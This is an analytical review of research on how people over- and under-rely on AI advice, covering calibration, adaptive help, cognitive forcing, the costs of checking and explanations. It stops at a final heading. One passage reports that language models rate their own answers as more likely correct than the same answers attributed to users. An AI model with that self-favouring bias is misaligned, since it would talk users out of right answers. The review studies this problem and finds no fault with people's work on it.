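People could make the comparison without a program if they knew how likely they were to be right. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured how much this self-knowledge helps. They showed 732 participants 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely the person in each photograph was to be over 21. About two-thirds of participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and participants knew that it was better than the average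 person but worse than the best.

Caplin and colleagues measured two traits on photographs that participants judged without the AI. Ability was the share of photographs they classified correctly. Calibration was the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy, so a smaller gap meant better calibration. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time has a gap of 15 percentage points.

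People working alone were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 6.9 percentage points on average. Less able people gained more. Among people of equal ability, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points. But 68% of those who saw the AI's estimates would have done better by always following them.

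Less confident people did relatively badly when the AI was wrong, so people who underrate themselves are more at risk of overreliance. More confident people did relatively badly when the AI was right, which puts those who overrate themselves more at risk of underreliance. Almost 80% of the participants were overconfident, so better self-knowledge would mainly have reduced underreliance in this task.

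*Knowing About Knowing* found the same link between overconfidence and underreliance in an experiment in which 249 people answered logic questions. Participants who overestimated their performance relied less on the AI than the others did.

The calibration measure that Caplin and colleagues used doesn't show whether people know which of their answers are likely to be wrong. Someone who is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but can't use that confidence to choose which answers to leave to the AI. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) applied the same measure to data from 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a percentage point more from AI. That difference is small, but the average gain from AI was also only half a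 point. The association was no longer statistically significant with a finer measure that compared confidence with accuracy at ten levels of confidence. The evidence that radiologists benefit from knowing which of their own answers to doubt is therefore weak.

Even people who know their own ability may not compare themselves with the AI separately for each task. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people predict how much water two imaginary crops needed, or delegate the predictions to an AI. Participants had a simple rule for the easier crop but had to work out the harder one themselves. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated the easier one less often, although the AI still made the best possible predictions for it. When the AI made errors on the easier crop, people sometimes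 delegated the harder one more often.

### Correcting self-confidence

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tested three ways to match people's confidence to their accuracy. In an experiment with 241 people and no AI, some participants had to think of reasons their answer might be wrong, and others could bet on each answer. A third group first did 20 practice cases with feedback on whether they were right and whether their confidence was too high or too low. Feedback and thinking of reasons both improved calibration, but betting did not reliably improve it. Participants found thinking of reasons mentally demanding. People who received no help had the worst calibration, yet they rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups rated theirs.

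The researchers then gave 117 people an AI that was right 75% of the time and showed its confidence. About half of them had the feedback session first. When people in this group disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the others to go with the more confident answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. They also rejected fewer of the AI's right answers, but their overreliance was not measurably lower.

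They also finished with higher accuracy, but practice may explain much of this. They had worked through 20 more cases with answers than the other group, and were right 78% of the time before seeing the AI's advice. When they initially disagreed with the AI, their final answers were not reliably more accurate than the other group's.

Following the more confident party leads to mistakes when the AI's confidence is misleading. People who had received feedback made more mistakes than those who hadn't when the AI was confident but wrong, or unsure but right. Calibrated confidence can't prevent this, because a calibrated AI is still wrong on 10% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence.

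Telling people how good they are can make their reliance on AI worse. In *Knowing About Knowing*, a tutorial showed participants the right answers and explained their mistakes. Their self-assessments became more accurate, and those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately. But those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and scored lower. The researchers suspect that these people learned they were better than they had thought and wrongly concluded that they were better than the AI. To compare themselves with the AI accurately, participants also needed to know how good it was.

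### Adapting help to people who overrely

Another approach is to measure how a user responds to wrong advice and adjust the help accordingly. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using a game in which people had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. Some puzzles were probes that came with deliberately wrong advice, similar to the planted mistakes in the reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose.

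In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with 147 people, the results of two probes were enough to predict with 92% accuracy whether someone was in the half of participants who overrelied more. Easy puzzles made better probes than hard ones, presumably because even careful people may follow wrong advice on a hard puzzle. The 92% may be too high, because the researchers seem to have included the probes when they calculated how much each person overrelied.

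In a second experiment with 526 people, the program classified each user after two probes, about six minutes into the game. For people who overrelied, it showed the AI's answer immediately when the AI was certain and hid it when the AI was uncertain. Other people always saw the AI's answer, but they had to answer first when the puzzle was easy and the AI was certain. With this adapted help, people who overrelied were 3 percentage points more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 points less accurate when they always saw the AI's answer first. But across all participants, adapting the help produced no reliable improvement.

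The experiment made the program's task unrealistically easy. It treated the AI as uncertain exactly when the AI's answer was wrong, so the program never hid a correct answer from the people who overrelied. An AI in real use will sometimes be wrong with high confidence, and this policy would then show people the wrong answer.

The results also don't show that the program needed to tell users apart. To test whether personalisation mattered, Swaroop and colleagues gave some of the more careful users the policy designed for people who overrelied. These users were about as accurate as those given the policy meant for them, and took about 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51. Hiding uncertain answers from everyone might have worked just as well.

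### Outdated estimates and hidden advice

People's habits can change within minutes, so an early estimate of them may soon be wrong. In the first alien experiment, the more careful users spent ten minutes on a mix of puzzles in which they saw the AI's answer first, answered first themselves or had no AI. They seem to have learned to check the AI's answers, and in the second half of the game they accepted only 22% of the wrong ones. In the second experiment, careful users switched to adapted help after only two probes, and later accepted 41% of the wrong answers. The program was meant to prevent overreliance, but it may have encouraged it by always showing these users the AI's answer, often before they had given their own.

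How often people accept an AI's findings also changes over the years. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. The averages therefore poorly predict what any one radiologist will do, and a measurement from the first months would soon be out of date.

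The program that Ma and colleagues built in 2023 doesn't update its model of the user. It also requires 20 answers and a set of corrected rules from each person, even for a task with only five facts per case. Few doctors could write down rules for reading a scan. If the program underestimates a doctor, it may lead them to give up a correct diagnosis, causing the overreliance it should prevent.

Hiding advice also raises questions of autonomy. A doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis may reasonably want to see everything the AI has found. Participants in the 2023 experiment didn't report feeling significantly less autonomous with the adaptive interfaces. But *Are You Really Sure?*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, criticises those interfaces for nudging users' choices. Adaptive workflow is easier to defend than adaptive recommendation because it delays the AI's answer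 but never withholds it. Systems that assign a case entirely to the person or the AI restrict the user's choice further.

### Case-by-case comparison for chatbots

Chatbot users rarely provide the repeated, similar cases that these estimates need. Someone may ask about a tax form, then a rash, then a birthday speech.

Even controlled studies have few cases per person. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who each answered 16 cases with and without a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the model. When a doctor was right alone and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Even with all 46 doctors pooled, the plausible range for that figure is 51% to 78%, and an estimate for a single doctor would be far less certain.

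Researchers have begun to build parts of this comparison for language models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) estimates how likely a language model is to answer a question correctly by training another model on records of which questions it got right. One version needs only the question, so a chatbot could warn users before answering a question it is likely to get wrong.

*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a company's assistant that estimates how expert each user is, both overall and in particular product areas, and adapts the content and style of its answers accordingly. The assistant doesn't use these estimates to advise users when to trust themselves over it. To do that, it would also need an estimate of how likely its own answer was to be right.

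A simpler idea is to have the chatbot judge both its own answer and the user's, which requires no history of the user. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, they estimated a nearly zero chance of being correct when the answer was presented as the user's, but up to 60% when it was presented as their own. A chatbot that compared answers this way would tend to talk users out of right answers. Hiding who gave which answer might reduce the bias, but the model would still need to recognise which one was right.

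## The view that people accept answers without thinking

Comparing the AI's chance of being right with one's own helps only people who stop to compare, and some researchers think that people often don't. On this view, people accept AI mistakes they could have caught because already having an answer removes their reason to work on the question. For example, someone who receives a cost estimate may never add up the figures, though they would have done so if the total had been missing.

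People who accept answers without thinking may still understand the AI's weaknesses. They may know that chatbots make arithmetic mistakes but not think of this when a chatbot gives them a total. If so, better information about where the AI fails would help little. The remedy would be cognitive forcing, an interface design that makes people think before they accept an answer.

### Fast intuition and slow reasoning

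This view draws on dual-process theories in psychology, which distinguish fast, automatic intuition from slow, effortful reasoning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the distinction as System 1 and System 2. *Low cognitive reflection predicts honesty for men but not for women* (2018) explains a standard example from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball actually costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The arithmetic is easy once someone notices that the first answer needs checking.

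Psychologists disagree about whether the mind has two separate systems. The argument about AI depends only on the weaker claim that people often settle for a quick answer when they could have worked out a better one.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply the idea to AI advice, arguing that people rarely examine each recommendation and instead adopt a general rule such as "this system is usually right". That would explain why adding explanations often fails to reduce overreliance. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without reading it closely enough to find the flaw. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, argue that AI systems should present conflicting arguments, but they did not test this on users.

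### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but still direct the reasoning. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

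Participants answered seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult GPT-4o in a chat window as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about a third of whom had no assistant. The others opened the chat with the assistant on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the assistant's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

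| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant gives right answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant gives wrong answers | 31.5% |

The lower two rows include puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

Access to the assistant also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65 for people without the assistant. Their confidence did not fall measurably when more of the assistant's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about as confident on puzzles where the assistant was wrong as on those where it was right.

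The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all puzzles. If the assistant made no difference when people left the chat closed, its wrong advice replaced a right answer on about 27% of the puzzles where they opened the chat. That would be about a third of the wrong answers they followed.

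People using the assistant solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, compared with 46% for people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong about half the time. However, the confidence of people using it rose by about twice as much as their accuracy.

Across all three experiments, Shaw and Nave looked at the cases in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They classified 73.2% of these as surrender, because the person followed the wrong answer, and 19.7% as offloading, because the person rejected it and solved the puzzle. In the other 7.1%, the person rejected the assistant's answer but gave another wrong one. Because these labels depend only on the person's answer, someone who studied the assistant's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, and so does someone who had already arrived at the same wrong answer.

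Time pressure is a more direct test, because it leaves less room for slow reasoning and so should increase surrender. In the second experiment, about half of the 485 people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the assistant, 32.6% of them were right, compared with 46.9% of those with unlimited time. But the people with limited time did not open the chat more often, and they followed its wrong answers about as often (72% compared with 75%).

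Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may hide part of the effect. In the pooled data, people under time pressure were less likely to both reject the assistant's wrong answer and solve the puzzle themselves. But most of that drop came from people who rejected the assistant's answer and still failed. The time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to solve the puzzles more than their willingness to disagree with the AI.

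### Who resisted

People who trusted AI more consulted the assistant more often and followed more of its wrong answers. Across the three experiments, wrong advice harmed people less if they had higher fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) or a high need for cognition (enjoyment of mental effort).

Some of this resistance consisted of not asking for advice. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed mental effort opened the chat less often, but once they had, they were not reliably better at rejecting wrong answers. In the second, only trust in AI predicted how often people followed the assistant after consulting it. These results give limited support to the idea that being thoughtful protects people from overreliance once they ask for advice.

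The puzzles also limit what the experiments show. Psychologists designed them so that a wrong answer feels right, and the assistant gave that answer. A chatbot that invents a court case makes a different kind of mistake, which a lawyer can't detect by reflection without looking up the case.

### Three ways to make people think first

If people fail to think because an answer is already there, an interface can hold the answer back. Medicine has long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs that apply the same principle to AI advice:

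- *On demand* hides the AI's suggestion until the user clicks a button, on the theory that people pay more attention to advice they have asked for.
- *Update* asks for the user's own answer first, then shows the suggestion and lets them revise. Any disagreement should make them curious about the AI's reasons.
- *Wait* shows a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI is processing the image. Meanwhile, the user can form a guess and later test the suggestion against it.

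Participants looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing another one, an error that a person could notice by looking carefully at the plate.

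Two ordinary interfaces showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Another group had no AI. The results cover 199 online workers, each of whom used two interfaces. The table shows how well they found the right ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Ordinary interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
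| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy with the ordinary interfaces, and the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of that loss. But accuracy over all questions hardly changed. The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer asking people for an answer first over making them wait.

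The evidence here that users dislike cognitive forcing is weaker than often claimed. Users rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the ordinary interfaces, but did not find the task more difficult. They also gave the forcing designs slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use them often, but these differences could be due to chance. People tended to do better on questions the AI got wrong when they trusted and liked the interface less. That does not show that disliking an interface improves decisions, since people who notice mistakes also have reason to trust the AI less.

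The dislike came mainly from people with a high need for cognition, who also seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, they chose both ingredients correctly 11% of the time with the forcing designs and 2% with the ordinary ones. Among people with a low need for cognition, the figures were 6% and 3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But they tested each group separately, and finding a significant effect in only one does not establish that the groups differ. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

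One finding fits poorly with the view that people overrely on AI because they are reluctant to think. With the ordinary interfaces, people who enjoyed mental effort followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. The others weren't right more often, because they made more mistakes of their own. Following wrong advice less often can therefore be a sign of carelessness.

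### Forcing designs for longer work

With a plan or a draft, a user has to judge a whole approach, so a delay may not be enough. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that direct attention to the reasoning behind the AI's work, in the experiment with five writing projects described earlier. They recruited 214 people in Britain and the United States, and assigned each to one of four versions:

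- *Assumptions* asked what the AI had taken for granted in a step of its plan. The user could choose an answer or write one.
- *What-if* asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it changed or failed.
- *Both* asked the first kind of question and then the second.
- The control version had only a button to proceed.

GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts in advance, so everyone saw the same ones. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered the questions for their version, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the planted error. One plan contained an unsuitable step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps.

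The only statistically significant difference in overreliance was between people who answered the assumptions questions, who missed the fewest planted errors, and those who answered the what-if questions, who missed the most. None of the three forcing designs reliably reduced overreliance compared with the control, so the results do not support the paper's conclusion that the assumptions questions did. The assumptions questions may only have done less harm than the what-if questions. Doubling the questions did not help either, although people rated that version the most helpful.

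A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses two of the unadjusted results. The assumptions group moves from the highest accuracy to the lowest, at 33%, compared with 52% for the control group, and accuracy is now higher on the faulty projects than on the sound ones. The researchers may have accidentally switched the codes for right and wrong. If so, this analysis would favour the assumptions questions over the control, but as printed it counts against them.

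In separate interviews with 12 people, the assumptions questions sometimes worked as intended. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing how to start checking it. The question prompted them to return to a step in the plan, and they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have. The same participant still preferred no questions in everyday tools.

Another way to make people think is to leave part of the reasoning to them. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested partial explanations of AI suggestions in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. If lack of engagement were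 the main problem, partial explanations should have worked better, but in these tasks seeing the full reasoning seems to have helped more than having to reconstruct it.

Forcing may work better in programming lessons, because learners are there to practice reasoning for themselves. Ghosh and colleagues describe an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which learners worked through the steps of a program before seeing the AI's code. This kept them engaged and discouraged passive copying.

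### Whether less acceptance means more thought

A drop in overreliance on an AI is evidence that people are thinking more only if they keep accepting its correct answers. Someone who rejected half of the answers by tossing a coin would also accept fewer wrong ones.

The results from Buçinca and colleagues allow a rough check. The AI was right on 75% of the questions, so accuracy on those questions follows from the other averages:

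accuracy when the AI is right = (accuracy on all questions − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) ÷ 0.75

This gives about 72% for the ordinary interfaces, 67% for the forcing designs and 40% for people without AI. The first row of the table below uses the 72% and 67% estimates. The second row comes from Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which some of the 450 participants received immediate feedback and payment for right answers.

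| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Meals: ordinary interfaces → forcing designs | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% |
| Puzzles: no payment or feedback → both | 88% → 92% | 80% → 58% |

In the meal task, the forcing designs led people to accept fewer of the AI's suggestions, but the drop was smaller for right suggestions than for wrong ones. Mere reluctance to use the AI would not produce this pattern. If the designs had only made people fall back on their unaided answers more often, regardless of what the AI suggested, their accuracy when the AI was right would have dropped to about 57%. It actually dropped to 67%. The 57% figure assumes that people fell back on their own answers on about 46% of questions, which is how often they would have had to do so to raise their accuracy from 8% to 27% when the AI was wrong. These estimates come from rounded averages, but they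 suggest that forcing improved people's judgement.

Forcing still did not improve people's overall accuracy, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. It raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on the questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 on the others. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong less than about one time in five, forcing would lower their overall accuracy, even though it helped them catch the AI's errors.

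Other evidence is less favourable. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first did not help people spot the AI's mistakes. In the study of AI-written plans, the assumptions group had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, as one would expect if they were thinking better, but neither rate differed reliably from the control group's.

The result is clearest in the puzzle experiment, where people given payment and feedback rejected more wrong answers and accepted more right ones. If the feedback had only taught them that the assistant was unreliable, they should have become more suspicious of its right answers too. They also solved more puzzles without the assistant, 64% compared with 42%, so they were probably thinking harder. Because payment and feedback came together, either might have been responsible.

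When the assistant was wrong, the participants who thought harder solved 45.5% of the puzzles, about 19 percentage points less than they did without it. The group without payment or feedback lost about 12 points. The difference between these losses is within the margin of error, and people who could solve more puzzles alone had more correct answers to lose. Still, there is no sign that thinking harder reduced the harm from the assistant's mistakes.

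Even if forcing clearly helped, that would not prove that people had previously failed to think. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for a suggestion loses no time by examining the plate while they wait. The wait may therefore help people who had already considered checking but decided it was not worth the time.

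## The view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit

People may also consider checking an AI's answer and decide that it isn't worth the effort. Someone who asks a chatbot how long a film lasts will probably accept the answer, because looking it up takes effort and a mistake would do little harm. The same person might look up the dose of a medicine, because a mistake could be dangerous. On this view, accepting an answer unchecked is a choice, and a sensible one when checking takes a lot of effort and errors are rare or do little harm.

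If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, urging them to think harder would achieve little. The remedy is to make checking easier or to make mistakes matter more to the person who could catch them.

### When checking pays

Checking an answer is worth the effort if:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × loss avoided > checking cost

Suppose an office assistant uses an AI to copy deadlines from contracts into a calendar. Checking a deadline takes 4 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error caught saves an hour of work later. If the AI gets 10% of deadlines wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, which is more than the 4 minutes it takes, so checking is worthwhile. If a newer version gets only 5% wrong, a check saves 2.4 minutes on average and is no longer worth the time.

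| Per 100 contracts | Older AI, checked | Newer AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 10 | 5 |
| Errors that get through | 2 | 5 |
| Minutes spent checking | 400 | 0 |
| Minutes lost to errors | 120 | 300 |
| Total minutes | 520 | 300 |

The assistant is right not to check the newer AI's work, because checking would raise the total time to 460 minutes. But the assistant now accepts all of the AI's errors instead of a fifth, so more get through, and overreliance is much worse by the usual measures.

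In practice, people can also check more or less thoroughly. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that is more likely to find an error the longer it lasts. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but costs 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking then pays only if the AI is wrong more than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the time. Above that threshold, the best checking time is:

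minutes of checking = 5 × ln(AI's error rate ÷ 0.85%)

This gives about 12 minutes of checking per draft for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than a minute for one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts still contain an error after checking, so the more accurate AI saves time but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through. People accept 85% of its errors, compared with 8.5% of the less accurate AI's. Making errors twice as quick to find would halve the number that get through.

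This view allows for misjudgement, because people weigh effort and benefit based on what they believe. In Lijo's example, someone who thinks the AI with a 10% error rate is wrong only 1% of the time saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Someone who overestimated the error rate tenfold would lose only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the model only on AI reviewers, so these figures are untested predictions about people.

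Catching an error is also of little use to someone who can't correct it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this in their version of the condition:

value of catching an error = gain from success × chance of succeeding alone − effort of redoing the task

In their illustration, success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure. If redoing the task takes 5 points of effort, catching an error is worth a net 5.5 points to someone who would succeed 75% of the time, but only 0.6 to someone who would succeed 40% of the time. The people with the most reason to check are therefore those who could have done the task themselves, who are also the people overreliance can harm.

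The employer may have more to lose than the worker. In the same illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 points to the employer. Huang and colleagues prove that AI can make some workers' output less valuable to their employer than it was without AI, even though every worker chooses rationally. They also show that a small difference in a worker's ability to check the AI's work can cause an abrupt switch from checking it to accepting all of it.

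### The recruiters' experiment

If people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, they should check a more accurate AI less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested this on 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and chose whom to interview based solely on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included mathematics scores, so Dell'Acqua could tell which decisions were right.

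The recruiters worked without AI or with one of three AI tools, assigned at random, and knew roughly how accurate their tool was. They received feedback on the first 12 applications. The table covers the other 32 and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI almost always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
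| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, as the view predicts. But they spent about as long as recruiters without any AI. So the weaker AI seems to have made people work longer, rather than the better one making them less attentive. Perhaps this was because they had to consider the weaker AI's advice as well as the application. The number of sections recruiters opened in each application did not differ reliably.

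The evidence for Dell'Acqua's conclusion that better AI can lead to worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in right decisions could easily be due to chance. The group with the weaker AI also did better on a second measure, which also counted recruiters' confidence, but that result was only borderline statistically significant.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have changed their behaviour. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

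The two AIs also made different mistakes, and some may have been easier to spot. For recruiters to follow 53% of the weaker AI's recommendations and still be right 75% of the time, they must have rejected about 95% of its wrong ones. By the same calculation, recruiters with the better AI rejected about 52% of its wrong recommendations. Unless one of the published figures is wrong, the weaker AI's mistakes must have been very obvious, and effort may explain little of the result.

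Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed it. Dell'Acqua's model assumes that a person who makes an effort always decides correctly. But recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time, so extra effort in this task could easily make decisions worse.

### The maze experiments

A stronger test is to vary how much effort checking takes while keeping the AI equally accurate. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) did this in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four possible exits from a maze could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time.

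Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could find the mistake. The researchers varied three things:

- **Difficulty of the task.** The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares.
- **Difficulty of the explanation.** The path was either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right".
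- **Reward.** In one study, participants earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right.

Participants practised with feedback, then received none during the main task. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong exits that they accepted.

| Change | Maze | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze → medium maze, no explanation | – | Rose |
| No explanation → highlighted path | Easy | No clear change |
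| No explanation → highlighted path | Medium | No clear change |
| No explanation → highlighted path | Hard | Fell |
| Written directions → highlighted path | Medium and hard | Fell |
| 1 cent → 50 cents | Hard | Fell |

In a small maze, the AI's explanation saves almost no effort because finding the exit is about as easy as following the AI's path. In a large maze, following a highlighted path is much quicker than searching for one. Written directions save little effort because people have to trace them square by square, and they were no better than no explanation.

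Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes. It didn't, and they suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough. That may be true, but the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a task has to be, so either result is consistent with it.

In a smaller exploratory study, 15 people saw the path coloured blue from the point where it went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong exit. This shows that people reject an answer when its error is obvious, which every account of overreliance would predict.

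The last study measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with the explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower payment to find the point at which people were indifferent. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. They valued explanations more when the explanations saved more effort, so they seem to have some sense of the effort involved.

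These results are good evidence that the effort of checking affects overreliance, but weaker evidence that people consciously decide whether to check. Someone who tries to solve a 50 × 50 maze and fails may also accept the AI's exit. The highlighted path would make that person's check more likely to succeed, even if they had always been willing to try. The effect of the reward shows that willingness matters, but we would also expect this effect if people accept answers without thinking and money makes them think.

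### When explanations help

The maze studies also help settle a dispute about explanations. Designers hoped that if an AI explained its answers, people would notice when the reasoning was bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. The participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered law school admission questions.

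Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that had most influenced the AI or a phrase chosen by a person. For law school questions, it was a short written argument for the answer.

On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% with them. Explanations didn't reliably improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more willing to accept it whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

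Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explanations improved accuracy by 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help only if they let people verify the AI's answer. For example, if an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that confirms it, the reader can check the answer at a glance. If it calls a film review positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the highlighting shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the critic liked the film.

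They sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed such a check. They report that people and AI together did better than either alone in all five results where it did, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people may have done as well with just the AI's answer and confidence.

Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes a pattern like this easy to find. One of the five successes is also doubtful, because Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed the same quiz experiment among those in which the AI would have done better alone.

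The maze studies don't have this problem, because the researchers varied the effort of checking within a single task and preregistered most of their predictions. Vasconcelos and colleagues also think the earlier explanations failed because judging a review was too easy for an explanation to save any effort, while the arguments for the law school answers were too hard to check. De Jong and colleagues found that full explanations of a route through a network reduced overreliance more than partial ones, which fits this account too.

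The evidence suggests that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than doing the task. Otherwise, they often make people more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. Few explanations make checking that easy outside puzzles and factual questions. The maze explanations were designed so that a wrong answer always came with a visible error. An AI that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan can list its reasons, but nobody can check the prediction until the loan is due.

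Even a checkable explanation may let a person confirm an AI's answer but not refute it. If an AI shows a valid path through a maze, the path proves that the maze has a solution. If the path goes through a wall, a solution may still exist, and the person has to search for one from the beginning.

### Paying people to admit that they don't know

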